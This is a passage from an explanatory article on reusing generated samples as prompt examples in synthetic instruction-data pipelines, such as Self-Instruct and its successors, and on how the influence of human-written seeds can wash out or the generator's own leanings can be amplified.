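# Reusing generated samples as prompt examples, and how human-written seeds lose their influence

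## How example pools work and what reusing generated samples means

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes for use in training. Much of it consists of instructions paired with responses, because training on such pairs turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests. People can write the pairs too, but this is slow and expensive. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out in *SELF-INSTRUCT* that annotators need creativity to invent new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that most of the tasks people write belong to a few popular kinds of language task.

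The usual way round this is to show a model a handful of examples and ask for more. The examples suggest what to write about and how to write it, where a bare request for "a task" would leave the model to produce whatever comes most readily. In the format of Wang and colleagues, a prompt looks like this (the tasks are invented for illustration):

```
Come up with a series of tasks:

Task 1: Convert this recipe from cups to grams.
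Task 2: Explain to a child why the moon has phases.
Task 3: Find the spelling mistakes in a paragraph.
Task 4: Write a slogan for a bicycle repair shop.
Task 5: Decide whether a review is positive or negative.
Task 6: List three arguments against homework.
Task 7: Plan a weekend in Lisbon on a small budget.
Task 8: Tell a friend that his business plan will fail.
Task 9:
```

The model carries on from "Task 9:" and may add several more tasks before it stops. Each one is a new sample.

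The eight examples come from the example pool. Before generation starts, the pool holds only seeds, which are examples that people wrote. Many pipelines then reuse generated samples by adding some of the output of the generator (the model doing the writing) to the pool, so Task 3 or Task 7 in a later prompt may be something the same model wrote earlier. Nothing in the prompt above marks which lines a person wrote, and the generator treats them all as examples. How long the seeds influence the output, and what replaces their influence, depends first on how the pipeline chooses the eight examples.

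### Five reuse rules

A reuse rule determines which samples appear in the next prompt. There are five main ones:

- Seeds only: generated samples go into the finished dataset but never into a prompt.
- Fixed quota: each prompt reserves some places for seeds and gives the rest to generated samples, as in Self-Instruct, where Wang and colleagues used six seeds and two generated tasks.
- Uniform draws: everything in the pool has the same chance of selection, whoever wrote it, so the seeds' share shrinks as the pool grows.
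- Last round only: a prompt contains nothing but the output of the round before. If each output is the next step's only input, the result is a transmission chain, like a game of telephone.
- By score: the samples with the best ratings become the next examples.

Any of these can work with a filter, meaning a rule, model or person that selects which generated samples enter the pool or a prompt. Examples of filters are a duplicate check and a second model that grades responses.

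The rule fixes how many examples in a prompt still come from people. It does not fix how much each example counts.

### Examples as evidence

In in-context learning, a model adjusts its output to the examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave an account that much later work builds on. In this account, training documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model that predicts them well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is reading. When given a list of examples, the model similarly infers a hidden concept that they share and continues accordingly.

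Put as a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis about the text before the examples are taken into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is how well the hypothesis predicts the examples. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes' rule to samples that one copy of a model passes to another. Its hypotheses can be abstract, such as how concise the writing should be or whether it should rhyme. Its prior includes the effect of the instruction in the prompt. This generator's prior is what the model tends to produce when the examples provide little evidence.

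Suppose a generator, given only the instruction, writes formally once for every four times it writes casually, so the prior odds of the "formal" hypothesis to the "casual" one are 1:4. Suppose also that each formal example is twice as likely under "formal" as under "casual", and each casual example the reverse. One formal seed then raises the odds to 1:2, and a second raises them to 1:1, which cancels the generator's initial bias. Any further formal seeds make formal output more likely than casual.

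| Examples in the prompt | Odds, formal to casual | Chance of formal output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1:4 | 20% |
| 2 formal | 1:1 | 50% |
| 8 formal | 64:1 | 98% |
| 6 formal, 2 casual | 4:1 | 80% |
| 4 formal, 4 casual | 1:4 | 20% |

The last two rows show the effect of reuse. When a casual sample replaces a formal seed, it removes evidence for "formal" and adds evidence against it, so two such swaps cut the odds of "formal" by a factor of sixteen. With four formal and four casual examples, the prompt favors neither style, and the generator writes as if it had seen no examples, even though half of them still come from people.

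In real language models, examples do not all count equally. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers as some persona would give them, then measured how often it answered a new question in character. They modelled the log odds of an in-character answer as a constant for the prior plus an evidence term that grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. Every example adds the same amount if α is zero, but later examples add less than earlier ones if α is positive. With α at one half, the generator in the table would need four formal examples to reach even odds instead of two. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's behaviour on held-out data, in experiments that also manipulated its internal activations.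 The fit is to averages over many prompts, so a single prompt can deviate from it.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Whether language models are really Bayesian is contested, and the strong version of the claim is almost certainly false. The original proof covers less than people sometimes assume. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues' result applies to an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random sources of text) under particular assumptions, and is not a theorem about arbitrary English prompts.

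The order of the examples also affects a language model's forecasts. A Bayesian's forecast should not change when the examples are shuffled, because the evidence is the same. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and measure how much the error worsens predictions. For two Qwen2.5 models predicting random sequences of two or four symbols, the extra loss after 256 examples was small, between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction, after a 1% uniform distribution was mixed in to guard against extreme forecasts. Those were clean statistical tasks with many examples, whereas a generation prompt has perhaps eight.

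Order effects also vary in direction. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models reading a sequence of coin flips discount the older ones. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in simulated trials with evidence from prosecution and defence, where strong early evidence influences how models treat later evidence. So there is no general rule for where in the prompt a seed has the most influence.

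Another test applies directly to reuse. A model answers a question, receives its own answer as an example, and answers again. That answer adds no new information, so a Bayesian's forecast would stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial tasks in 2024, and the models failed it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried it on ordinary multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt began with five answers that the researchers had sampled independently from the same model, most of the drift disappeared. Kim and colleagues add that a stable average does not prove that the process is Bayesian.

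Order sensitivity probably does not fully explain such failures. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes transformers trained to choose between options with uncertain rewards. They still failed this test after a change to their architecture made order irrelevant. These models are specialised, so the result is weak evidence at best about a generator of instructions.

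Models do worst when asked directly for probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior, a full description of some fictional protein classes and a series of measurements, and asked for the posterior. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were far off after only a few measurements. Recent models with reasoning switched on came close to the exact answer wherever a closed formula existed. It is hard to know what this implies for a pipeline, because a generator that continues a task list never outputs a probability, and a model can pick up a style without being able to calculate how strongly the examples support it.

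A rougher version of the formula is still useful, in which examples pull the output one way and the prior pulls it back. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested leaned towards heads before seeing any flips, and that models without instruction training gave heads around 60–80% of the time whatever bias the prompt described in words. As few as three example flips noticeably reduced the error. A hundred did not remove it completely, and most of what remained came from bad priors rather than bad updating. For some models, the examples outweigh an explicit instruction. The 2:1 in the worked case was chosen for convenience, and a real pipeline probably won't have a single such number.

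### What a seed can pass on

A seed might pair Task 8 above with a short, warm letter telling the friend that his plan will lose money and why. This seed carries at least four things: a topic (money between friends), a format (a short letter), a tone (warm), and a stance on what is right (a friend owes the truth even when it hurts). A sample generated from it might keep the topic, format and tone but lose the stance, as would another short, warm letter about money between friends that praises a hopeless plan.

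Topic and format seem to pass most easily from the examples to new samples. Wang and colleagues note that coding tasks in the prompt raise the chance of new coding tasks, and that answers written in code help the model answer in code. Kim and colleagues included a dummy sequence of answers in their prompts to show the layout, and according to their analysis, the models copied the layout but ignored the specific answers.

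Tone carries over less reliably, at least when it belongs to a particular writer. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which mostly used prompts with five writing samples, concludes that models still struggle to imitate the implicit styles of everyday authors. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that each author's samples combine a style with that author's usual subjects, so a model trying to imitate the style may copy the subject. A broad register such as "formal" is easier to imitate than one person's style, and neither paper shows that models fail to pick up such a register from examples.

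Examples can also pass on a stance. Bigelow and colleagues tested personas that included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model initially gave these attitudes low probability, but enough examples still brought its answers into line with them. However, this could take dozens of examples, all supporting the same persona, and the model only had to answer yes or no. Eight mixed examples of free text are much weaker evidence about what their writers thought was right.

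### Washout and two kinds of amplification

Washout is the loss of a property of the seeds as the output returns to the generator's prior. Amplification is the growth of a property beyond its starting level over successive rounds. The property can come from the seeds or from the generator. If half the seed letters open with a compliment, the generator rarely writes one on its own, and nearly all the letters have one after ten rounds, then a property of the seeds has grown. If the generator has a habit that the seeds lack, and the habit becomes more common than it is when the generator writes without examples, then a property of the generator's prior has grown. Telling these apart requires measuring how common the property is among the seeds and in output the generator writes without examples.

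The seeds' influence can wash out and the generator's prior can be amplified in the same run. Suppose that all the seed letters are candid, but that without examples the generator writes false reassurance in 60% of its letters. In the first round, with only seeds in the prompt, the rate might be 10%. As reassuring letters enter the pool, the rate climbs over several rounds to 60%, and the seeds' stance has washed out. If the rate then rises to 85%, the reused samples are amplifying the generator's prior by making it write false reassurance more often than it would without examples.

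Whether the climb stops at 60% depends on how the model turns a posterior into text. In theory, a generator that picks hypotheses in proportion to their probability ends up back at its prior. One that always picks the most probable hypothesis overshoots, turning a 60–40 leaning into near-certainty. Ren and colleagues prove a result of this second kind. After enough rounds, all the probability is on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior, and even a hypothesis that was almost as probable is left with none. A filter changes the outcome by ruling out some hypotheses, so the peak must be among those that remain.

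The influence of seeds is hard to measure when they agree with the generator's prior. If the generator with 4:1 odds in favour of casual writing is given eight casual seeds, the odds rise to 1,024:1 and almost all the output is casual. If the seeds then lose all influence, 80% of the output is still casual. An observer who looks only at later rounds would conclude that the seeds' influence had largely lasted, when the generator would have written the same thing without them. The same problem arises with seeds that are polite, helpful or opposed to cruelty, if the generator already leans that way. Testing whether seeds still have influence requires looking at properties on which they and the generator disagree, or running the pipeline again with different seeds and comparing the results.

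Reusing generated samples as prompt examples leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so its prior is the same in every round, and removing the samples from the prompt removes their effect. Retraining on generated data changes the weights and therefore the prior, so the change persists even when the prompt is empty. A pipeline can do either without the other, but Ren and colleagues argue that both shift the output in a similar direction, because training also makes a model more likely to produce the samples it learned from.

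## Self-Instruct: six human examples and two generated ones per prompt

In 2022, GPT-3 could continue almost any text but was poor at following instructions. On a benchmark of 119 language tasks, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Wang and colleagues wanted to fix this with training data that GPT-3 generated itself, with very little human work. Each prompt in their pipeline, Self-Instruct, contains six human-written examples and two generated ones, so the human share stays at three quarters however large the pool of generated examples grows.

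### The pipeline step by step

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote all 175 of the human-written tasks, without referring to existing datasets. Each task had an instruction and one instance, which consisted of an input (if the task needed one) and an output. Twenty-five were classification tasks, where the output had to come from a short list of labels, such as "satisfied" and "unsatisfied".

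Generation then ran as a loop:

1. The program filled the eight-task prompt with instructions from the pool, and GPT-3 continued the list. It had to stop at Task 16, so one prompt gave at most seven new instructions.
2. GPT-3 judged whether each new instruction described a classification task. Its examples for this step were 31 seed instructions, 12 of them classification tasks and 19 not.
3. GPT-3 wrote one or more instances for each instruction. For ordinary tasks it wrote the input and then the output. For classification tasks it wrote a label and then an input to match.
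4. Filters removed faulty or repetitive material, along with instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model usually can't handle. The remaining instructions joined the pool.

The loop ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, and cost about $600. At seven instructions per prompt, that took at least 7,500 prompts, so the average seed appeared more than 250 times.

When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this data, its benchmark score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. That was close to the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations.

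The data was much less reliable than this result might suggest. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions with one instance each and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but that only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and only 54% of the samples had nothing wrong with them.

### Only the instructions were reused

Self-Instruct reused GPT-3's instructions as prompt examples but not its answers, although Wang and colleagues describe adding whole tasks to the pool. The prompts for new instructions list only instructions. The prompts for inputs and outputs used a fixed set of seed tasks, according to a footnote, and the printed templates contain six worked tasks for ordinary instructions and seven for classification. Every answer in the dataset therefore came from a prompt whose worked examples were human-written.

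One benefit is that bad answers could not lead to more bad answers, because the 42% of outputs that failed the check never served as examples. Invalid instructions, such as the paper's "The house on fire! go!", could still serve as examples. If 8% of the generated instructions in the pool were invalid, about 15% of prompts would have contained at least one.

The same design limits which parts of a seed could influence the generated samples. If the warm, candid letter to a friend whose business plan will fail had been one of the 175 seeds, the prompts for new instructions would have included only its instruction, "Tell a friend that his business plan will fail." The letter itself could have influenced the samples only if the researchers had picked it for the fixed set.

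Judging by the printed templates, 162 of the 175 seed answers never served as examples. The 13 that did are mostly practical, such as exercises for losing belly fat, a temperature conversion, a sorted list, and a polite email turning down a job. GPT-3's own answers averaged 18.9 words, which leaves little room for tone anyway.

Self-Instruct therefore cannot show whether human values lose their influence when a model's responses return to its prompts. The range of tasks in the dataset could still drift, and that range reflects values to some extent. The seeds include requests to detect hate speech and to identify biases in sentences, and their writers presumably think these things are worth catching. If such requests became rarer among the generated instructions, some of the seed writers' priorities would be lost.

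### A filter that compares wording

A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. In its usual form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the number of words in the shared series, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0.

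Suppose the pool contains the nine-word instruction "Tell a friend that his business plan will fail", and GPT-3 proposes three others (the examples are invented):

| Proposed instruction | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a friend that his business plan will succeed | 8 | 0.89 | rejected |
| Break the news to an investor that her startup is doomed | 1 | 0.10 | admitted |
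| Convince an investor that her doomed startup is brilliant | 1 | 0.11 | admitted |

The filter rejects the first proposal as a near-copy, even though it calls for the opposite message. It accepts the other two with almost the same score, although one calls for honesty and the other for flattery.

This filter makes the generated instructions in the pool less similar in wording to the seeds than GPT-3's raw output. Six of the eight examples in each prompt are seeds, so some of GPT-3's proposals will resemble them closely, and the filter removes the closest. Each admitted instruction also blocks near-copies of itself, so fewer phrasings are available as the pool grows.

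*SeDi-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025), a cheaper successor to Self-Instruct, found that Self-Instruct had to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and that the share it discarded rose as the pool grew. These figures come from a later OpenAI model, so the rate for GPT-3 may have been different. Other pipelines have kept the threshold anyway, including *SeRL* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning with little data, which rejects instructions that score above 0.7.

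Wang and colleagues plotted each generated instruction's overlap with its most similar seed and concluded that a decent number overlapped little with any seed. The filter guarantees part of that result, because it excluded any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against a seed. The plot also combines the whole run, so it doesn't show whether later instructions were further from the seeds than earlier ones.

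### What distance in wording says about values

On its own, the low overlap between GPT-3's instructions and the seeds is very little evidence of whether the generated tasks reflected the same priorities as the seeds, because people with the same priorities can write very different instructions. Besides the seeds, some of the researchers wrote 252 test instructions based on practical uses of language models. On average, the test instruction most similar to a given seed had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.34, even though overlapping groups of people wrote the two sets and their values presumably did not change in between.

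Wording and meaning can drift together. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that prompting a model with examples produced more varied vocabulary than having it continue a human text, but also more drift in meaning. A measure of general meaning might therefore seem a better test than a measure of wording for whether the seeds still have influence.

It has the same weakness, though. *Loong* (2025) uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to compare several ways of generating advanced physics questions. On a two-dimensional map of these embeddings, Self-Instruct questions often lay further from the seeds than questions from ordinary prompting with examples. Such maps distort distances, so this is only a rough indication.

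The Self-Instruct questions were, however, closer to the seeds in difficulty. GPT-4.1 mini answered 71.8% of the seed questions correctly, 83% of the Self-Instruct questions and 92% of those from ordinary prompting. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it also depends on whether the generated reference answers are right. Still, samples can move away from their seeds in one respect while staying close in another. Finding out whether values survive requires measuring them directly, for instance by counting how many seeds and how many generated instructions ask for help detecting prejudice.

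### Signs of GPT-3's own leanings

The published figures let us compare the seeds with the output only by type of task, not by values. Classification tasks made up 14% of the seeds (25 of 175) and 22% of the generated instructions (11,584 of 52,445), so the mix of tasks shifted noticeably even with six seeds in every prompt.

This may be because GPT-3 leaned towards classification tasks, or because the novelty filter let more of them through. GPT-3 also labelled the generated instructions, whereas people had labelled the seeds, so it may have applied the classification label too freely. Wang and colleagues do not report how often GPT-3 writes classification tasks when given no examples, so readers cannot tell from their figures which explanations are correct.

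The clearest evidence of a prior in Self-Instruct comes from the inputs. When GPT-3 wrote inputs for a task such as detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every instance would have had the same answer. For classification tasks, the pipeline therefore has GPT-3 write the label first, such as "ungrammatical", and then a sentence that fits it. Wang and colleagues still list unbalanced labels as a limitation of the method, and attribute them to the model's prior biases.

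Reuse cannot have caused this imbalance, because the prompts used to generate instances contained only human-written examples. The imbalance is evidence that GPT-3's biases could affect its output despite those examples.

The settings for generating instructions may also have strengthened those leanings. GPT-3 sampled each word from only the most probable options that together made up half the total probability, which favours typical continuations over rare ones. A penalty on words that had already appeared encouraged a more varied vocabulary, but the cutoff still left little room for unlikely text. This is only a plausible reading, since nobody ran the pipeline with different settings for comparison.

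Wang and colleagues also warn that the iterative process could amplify social biases, such as stereotypes or slurs about gender and race, but they did not test for this. An instruction that takes a stereotype for granted can enter the pool, appear in later prompts and encourage similar instructions, which the novelty filter will let through as long as their wording is new. However, only two of the eight examples in each prompt are generated, which limits this spread. A stereotype in one of GPT-3's answers could not spread this way at all, because the prompts reuse only the instructions.

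The researchers also expected most of the gains to be in the kinds of task common in GPT-3's training text, with weaker results on uncommon and creative instructions. If so, the unusual seeds would have the least influence on the finished dataset.

### The untested quota

Wang and colleagues include two generated instructions "to promote diversity" and give no other reason. They do not compare the six-to-two split with eight seeds, four of each, or any other quota. They also do not measure how the instructions changed from one round to the next.

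The researchers trained GPT-3 on different amounts of the data and had people rate its responses to the 252 test instructions. The ratings improved as the data grew but were almost flat after 16,000 instructions. The researchers drew the smaller sets from the finished dataset, so the set of 16,000 was not simply the first 16,000 that GPT-3 wrote. The plateau therefore does not measure drift or show that the pipeline had stopped producing novel instructions by then. Training data often has diminishing returns even when its quality is constant. Better answers helped more than additional data at that stage. When a newer InstructGPT rewrote all the outputs, the trained model's results improved by 10%.

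A later system provides some support for the claim about diversity. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that builds a small specialised model from a user's description of a task and, optionally, a few examples. To generate training data, the tool adds a random sample of its earlier output to the user's examples. This step reduced the number of duplicates among 200 generated question-answering examples from 120 to 25.

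That is a big difference, but the test compares reuse with no reuse on a single task, and doesn't vary the proportion. The tool also needs reuse much more than Self-Instruct does. A user might provide three examples, and without reuse every prompt would contain the same three. Self-Instruct can choose six seeds from 175 in more than 36 billion ways, so its prompts would vary a great deal even without generated instructions.

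Reuse did not remove all the repetition in Prompt2Model either. Of 5,000 generated Japanese requests for short programs, 45 asked in different words for the largest number in a list. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that the generator, GPT-3.5, struggles to write varied text in languages other than English.

Published comparisons of different quotas are hard to find. CAMEL-AI, an open-source toolkit for building systems of language-model agents, lists the original six-to-two split in its documentation as the default for its version of Self-Instruct, though users can change it. Alpaca, a well-known successor from 2023, stopped reusing generated samples as prompt examples. A comment in its code, reproduced in Hack Liberty's *generate instruction*, reads "only sampling from the seed tasks".

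### Successors that replace their seeds

Reserving six places in each prompt for seed tasks preserves human influence only if those tasks remain human-written. SeDi-Instruct starts with the same 175 seed tasks as Self-Instruct but gradually replaces some of them with generated ones. Each of its prompts contains three tasks from the current seed set, and GPT-3.5 continues the list.

Each task's score is the share of instructions generated from prompts that include it that passed the novelty filter. If 21 of 25 instructions have passed, the score is 0.84. If the next prompt with that task produces five more and four pass, the score becomes 25/30, or about 0.83. The pipeline removes tasks with low scores.

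The replacements come from training a smaller model on the generated data. Every ten steps, the pipeline finds the batch with the largest gradient norm, roughly the one that would change the model's weights most, and takes instructions from it that are unlike those already in the set. Kim, Kim and Lee also call these new tasks seeds, although no person wrote them. In effect, the pipeline chooses which examples to reuse by score and reserves no places for human ones.

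The printed scores suggest which human tasks drop out first. The lowest-scoring tasks include completing a paragraph about financial technology (0.59), writing a regular expression (a pattern for searching text; 0.62) and sorting a list of numbers (0.62). The highest-scoring include describing how a stereotype could harm someone (0.81), explaining thunder (0.81) and writing a recommendation letter (0.80).

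The task about stereotypes scores well because prompts that contain it lead to instructions with new wording, so this rule would keep it longer than the sorting task. The task clearly carries a moral stance, but that doesn't affect its score. The rule would remove an equally humane task that led to repetitive instructions.

The original tasks may also have an advantage over their replacements, because part of their score comes from early on, when the pool is small and most new instructions pass the filter. Tasks that join later are scored only once the pool is crowded and fewer new instructions pass. Kim, Kim and Lee also loosened the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, which reduced the share of rejected instructions from about half to roughly 20%.

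Their pipeline needed 36% fewer calls to GPT-3.5 than Self-Instruct, and the trained model's average benchmark score rose slightly, from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% improvement they advertise is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the win rate rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. This comparison changes both the filter and the seed set, so it can't isolate the effect of replacing seeds.

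It provides even less evidence about values. Kim, Kim and Lee acknowledge that they did not pay serious attention to safety, and in their case studies the trained model answered harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused. This is weak evidence that the human-written seeds lost their influence, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained specifically to handle such requests, and there is no indication that the original 175 tasks taught refusal.

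*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole set of tasks in every round, and it does report figures by round. It starts with 639 tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites these into harder tasks, and the versions that pass automatic checks become the only material for the next round, so the original tasks disappear from the prompts after the first round. Fifteen rounds produced 37,484 tasks.

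Li and colleagues classify each task by the subject of its original ancestor, so a task descended from a database seed counts as a database task even if fourteen later rewrites have turned it into something else. Classified this way, the mix of subjects changed little. The effective number of subject areas, which gives little weight to very small ones, went from 11.22 among the seeds to 11.09 in the last round. Li and colleagues also limit how many tasks from one parent, or from one category, can go on to the next round, which helps to keep the proportions steady. The figures therefore mainly show that most families of tasks survived. They don't measure how much the later tasks still resembled the seeds.

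Some small families disappeared even with these limits. Machine learning made up 0.3% of the seeds and was gone by the fifth round. The tasks also became much harder. The median reference solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve under the strictest criterion fell from 72% to 4%. Every rewrite had to extend the solution it started from, which is enough to explain that growth without appealing to the seeds or a habit of the generator.

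## Pipelines that prompt only with human examples

If generated samples never return to the prompt, every prompt draws on the same human-written seeds, so the seeds influence the output of the thousandth prompt as strongly as that of the first. In the earlier example of formal and casual writing, eight formal seeds give formal output 98% of the time, however long the pipeline runs. The seeds' influence may be weak from the start, but it can't fade from round to round, which makes these pipelines a useful comparison for those that reuse output. The main risk is that the output stays too close to the same few examples.

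### Fifteen examples in five fixed prompts

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) built a large dataset from 15 examples, split into five sets of three. Each prompt contained one set, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote a fourth example. The researchers call the original examples manually constructed and estimate that writing them would take about an hour, but they took them from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks.

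With only five different prompts, variety had to come from random sampling, so the model sampled from the most likely words that together made up 99% of the probability, compared with 50% in Self-Instruct. Simple filters removed incomplete examples, copies of the seeds and duplicates, which left 68,478 examples, or about 13,700 per prompt. A language model then rephrased the instructions, and combining the new phrasings with the existing inputs brought the total to 240,670 examples.

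The five prompts produced surprisingly varied examples. A sample of 200 contained 117 kinds of task, and the inputs were less similar to each other than those in Super-Natural Instructions. A model trained on the data kept improving up to 64,000 examples, whereas the ratings for Self-Instruct were almost flat after 16,000. Those tests used different models and measures, so they don't show that reuse is harmful, but the fixed prompts clearly kept producing useful examples as the dataset grew.

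Honovich and colleagues also generated 2,000 examples from each set separately, which gives a rare measurement of how strongly seeds affect the output. Each example had a field for constraints, such as "answer True or False", which could be "None". In one set, only one of the three seeds had constraints, and 31% of the output did. In the other four sets, at least two of the three seeds had them, as did 56% to 99% of the output. The seeds evidently affected how often the generator wrote constraints, although there is no figure for how often it does so without examples.

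The same test shows a drawback of having so few seeds. A model trained on data from the set with few constraints scored 41.9 on a validation test, while the other four sets gave scores between 46.0 and 46.9. A mixture of all five gave 46.1. If a pipeline had used only the set with few constraints, that flaw would have affected the whole dataset.

All 15 seeds shared the rigid format of Super-Natural Instructions, so mixing could not remove it. Honovich and colleagues think their trained model relied on this format too much. Adding the rephrased instructions raised the model's score on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, from 42.0 to 50.7, but lowered its score on Super-Natural Instructions from 51.9 to 49.3.

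The seeds had much less influence on the answers. The prompts contained no answers, and text-davinci-002 answered each new task without any examples, so it had no human-written answer whose tone or stance it could copy. Dromedary, which aligns a model using a few hand-written demonstrations, does keep human-written answers in its prompts.

### Reuse within a single list

Alpaca uses only seeds in its prompts, but it removes new instructions that are near-copies of either the seeds or earlier output. The instructions that enter the dataset can therefore change over time even though the prompts do not.

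A small amount of reuse can also happen within a single response. According to the documentation for *Stanford Alpaca*, the pipeline generates 20 instructions at once. A language model reads all the preceding text as it writes, so the first generated instruction becomes an example for the second, and by the end of the list the generated instructions can outnumber the seeds. The next prompt starts again with only seeds. Comparing the first and last instructions in many such lists would be an easy way to test how quickly the seeds lose influence. *Unnatural Instructions* doesn't have this kind of reuse, because each prompt produces a single example.

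### The cost of staying close to the seeds

Keeping the seeds in every prompt can make the output too similar to them. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, ran into this with mathematics. They were training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by having it attempt each problem several times and rewarding correct answers. The model learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all succeed or all fail. This was the case for about 88% of the 78,000 problems they had collected.

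To get more useful problems, Lu and colleagues gave a stronger model a seed problem with its solution and asked for a new problem based on it. They kept the new problems that gpt-oss-120b solved in some attempts but not all. One pass of training on 2,195 seeds gave an average score of 65.3 on four competition benchmarks, while one pass on about the same number of derived problems gave 63.9.

Lu and colleagues report no spread for these averages, so a gap of 1.4 points is weak evidence that the derived problems were worse, though it suggests they were not much better. Derived problems did help in a separate, longer run on eight benchmarks, where they raised the model's average from 61.2 to 66.8, almost the same as the 67.0 it reached with the most suitable existing problems.

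The researchers' explanation is that many derived problems were shallow variants. They asked GPT-5.6 to rate 300 pairs of seeds and derived problems from 1 to 5 on how well the derived problem preserved the seed's reasoning and on how new it was. Paraphrases, changes of setting and changes of numbers did not count as new. Only 3% of the pairs scored at least 4 on both.

Generating more candidates helped only partly. With one candidate for each of 64 seeds, 17 seeds yielded a problem that the judge considered reasonably new. With 387 candidates in total from the same seeds, 29 did. Lu and colleagues' own method yielded such a problem for 45 seeds with one candidate per seed, though each candidate took far more computation to produce.

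Their method, also called MagicBeanStalk, breaks a seed into easier subproblems, writes harder versions of these, and combines the new versions into a full problem. The prompt for the last step contains the generated subproblems, along with the original seed and its subproblems as a pattern. This resembles reusing generated samples while keeping a seed in the prompt. Training on the resulting problems gave a score of 69.2 on the four benchmarks, but the method also adds the decomposition and several checks, so reuse alone may not explain the improvement.

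Staying close to the seeds may be less of a problem for values than for mathematics. A request for a candid letter about a failing café is a shallow variant of one about a failing startup, but it requires the same honesty, which a more original request might not. Lu and colleagues measured whether reasoning was preserved, which doesn't settle whether a moral stance would be.

### Human problems compared with generated ones

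Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, compared human data with Self-Instruct and with few-shot synthesis, which shows the generator seed examples and asks for similar ones. These were the results for Qwen-3-4B, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average |
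|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.63 ± 0.18 | 69.55 ± 0.25 | 80.80 ± 0.32 | 40.40 ± 0.65 | 71.10 |
| Human data | 94.28 ± 0.22 | 70.40 ± 0.31 | 81.60 ± 0.40 | 41.41 ± 0.71 | 71.92 |
| Self-Instruct | 93.79 ± 0.28 | 70.12 ± 0.35 | 81.00 ± 0.45 | 40.90 ± 0.81 | 71.45 |
| Few-shot synthesis | 93.58 ± 0.30 | 70.01 ± 0.38 | 80.80 ± 0.42 | 40.40 ± 0.76 | 71.20 |

Standard deviations are reported for the individual benchmarks but not for the averages. Luo and colleagues treat a gap in their own results as unlikely to be noise if it exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. By that test, the only clear difference among the three kinds of training data is between human data and few-shot synthesis on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Self-Instruct and few-shot synthesis are within one standard deviation of each other on every benchmark.

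Results from the other models add little evidence about which generation method is better. Self-Instruct had the higher average on three of the five models tested, and few-shot synthesis on two. Luo and colleagues also don't specify how their version of Self-Instruct mixed seeds with generated tasks, so the comparison may not show the effect of reuse at all.

The advantage of human data is more consistent, because training on it alone gave a higher average than either method in all five models. If human data and Self-Instruct were equally good, human data would have the higher average in all five about 3% of the time. The models in the generated conditions trained on the same human problems, plus 500 generated ones in each of five rounds, so the generated problems seem to have slightly hurt performance. Incorrect answers probably don't explain this, because gpt-5-mini checked and corrected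 the answers.

These scores all measure reasoning. Two datasets could produce the same arithmetic score while encouraging very different attitudes to honesty or cruelty, so the small gaps are not evidence that the seeds' values survived.

### Why strong skills improved and weak ones got worse

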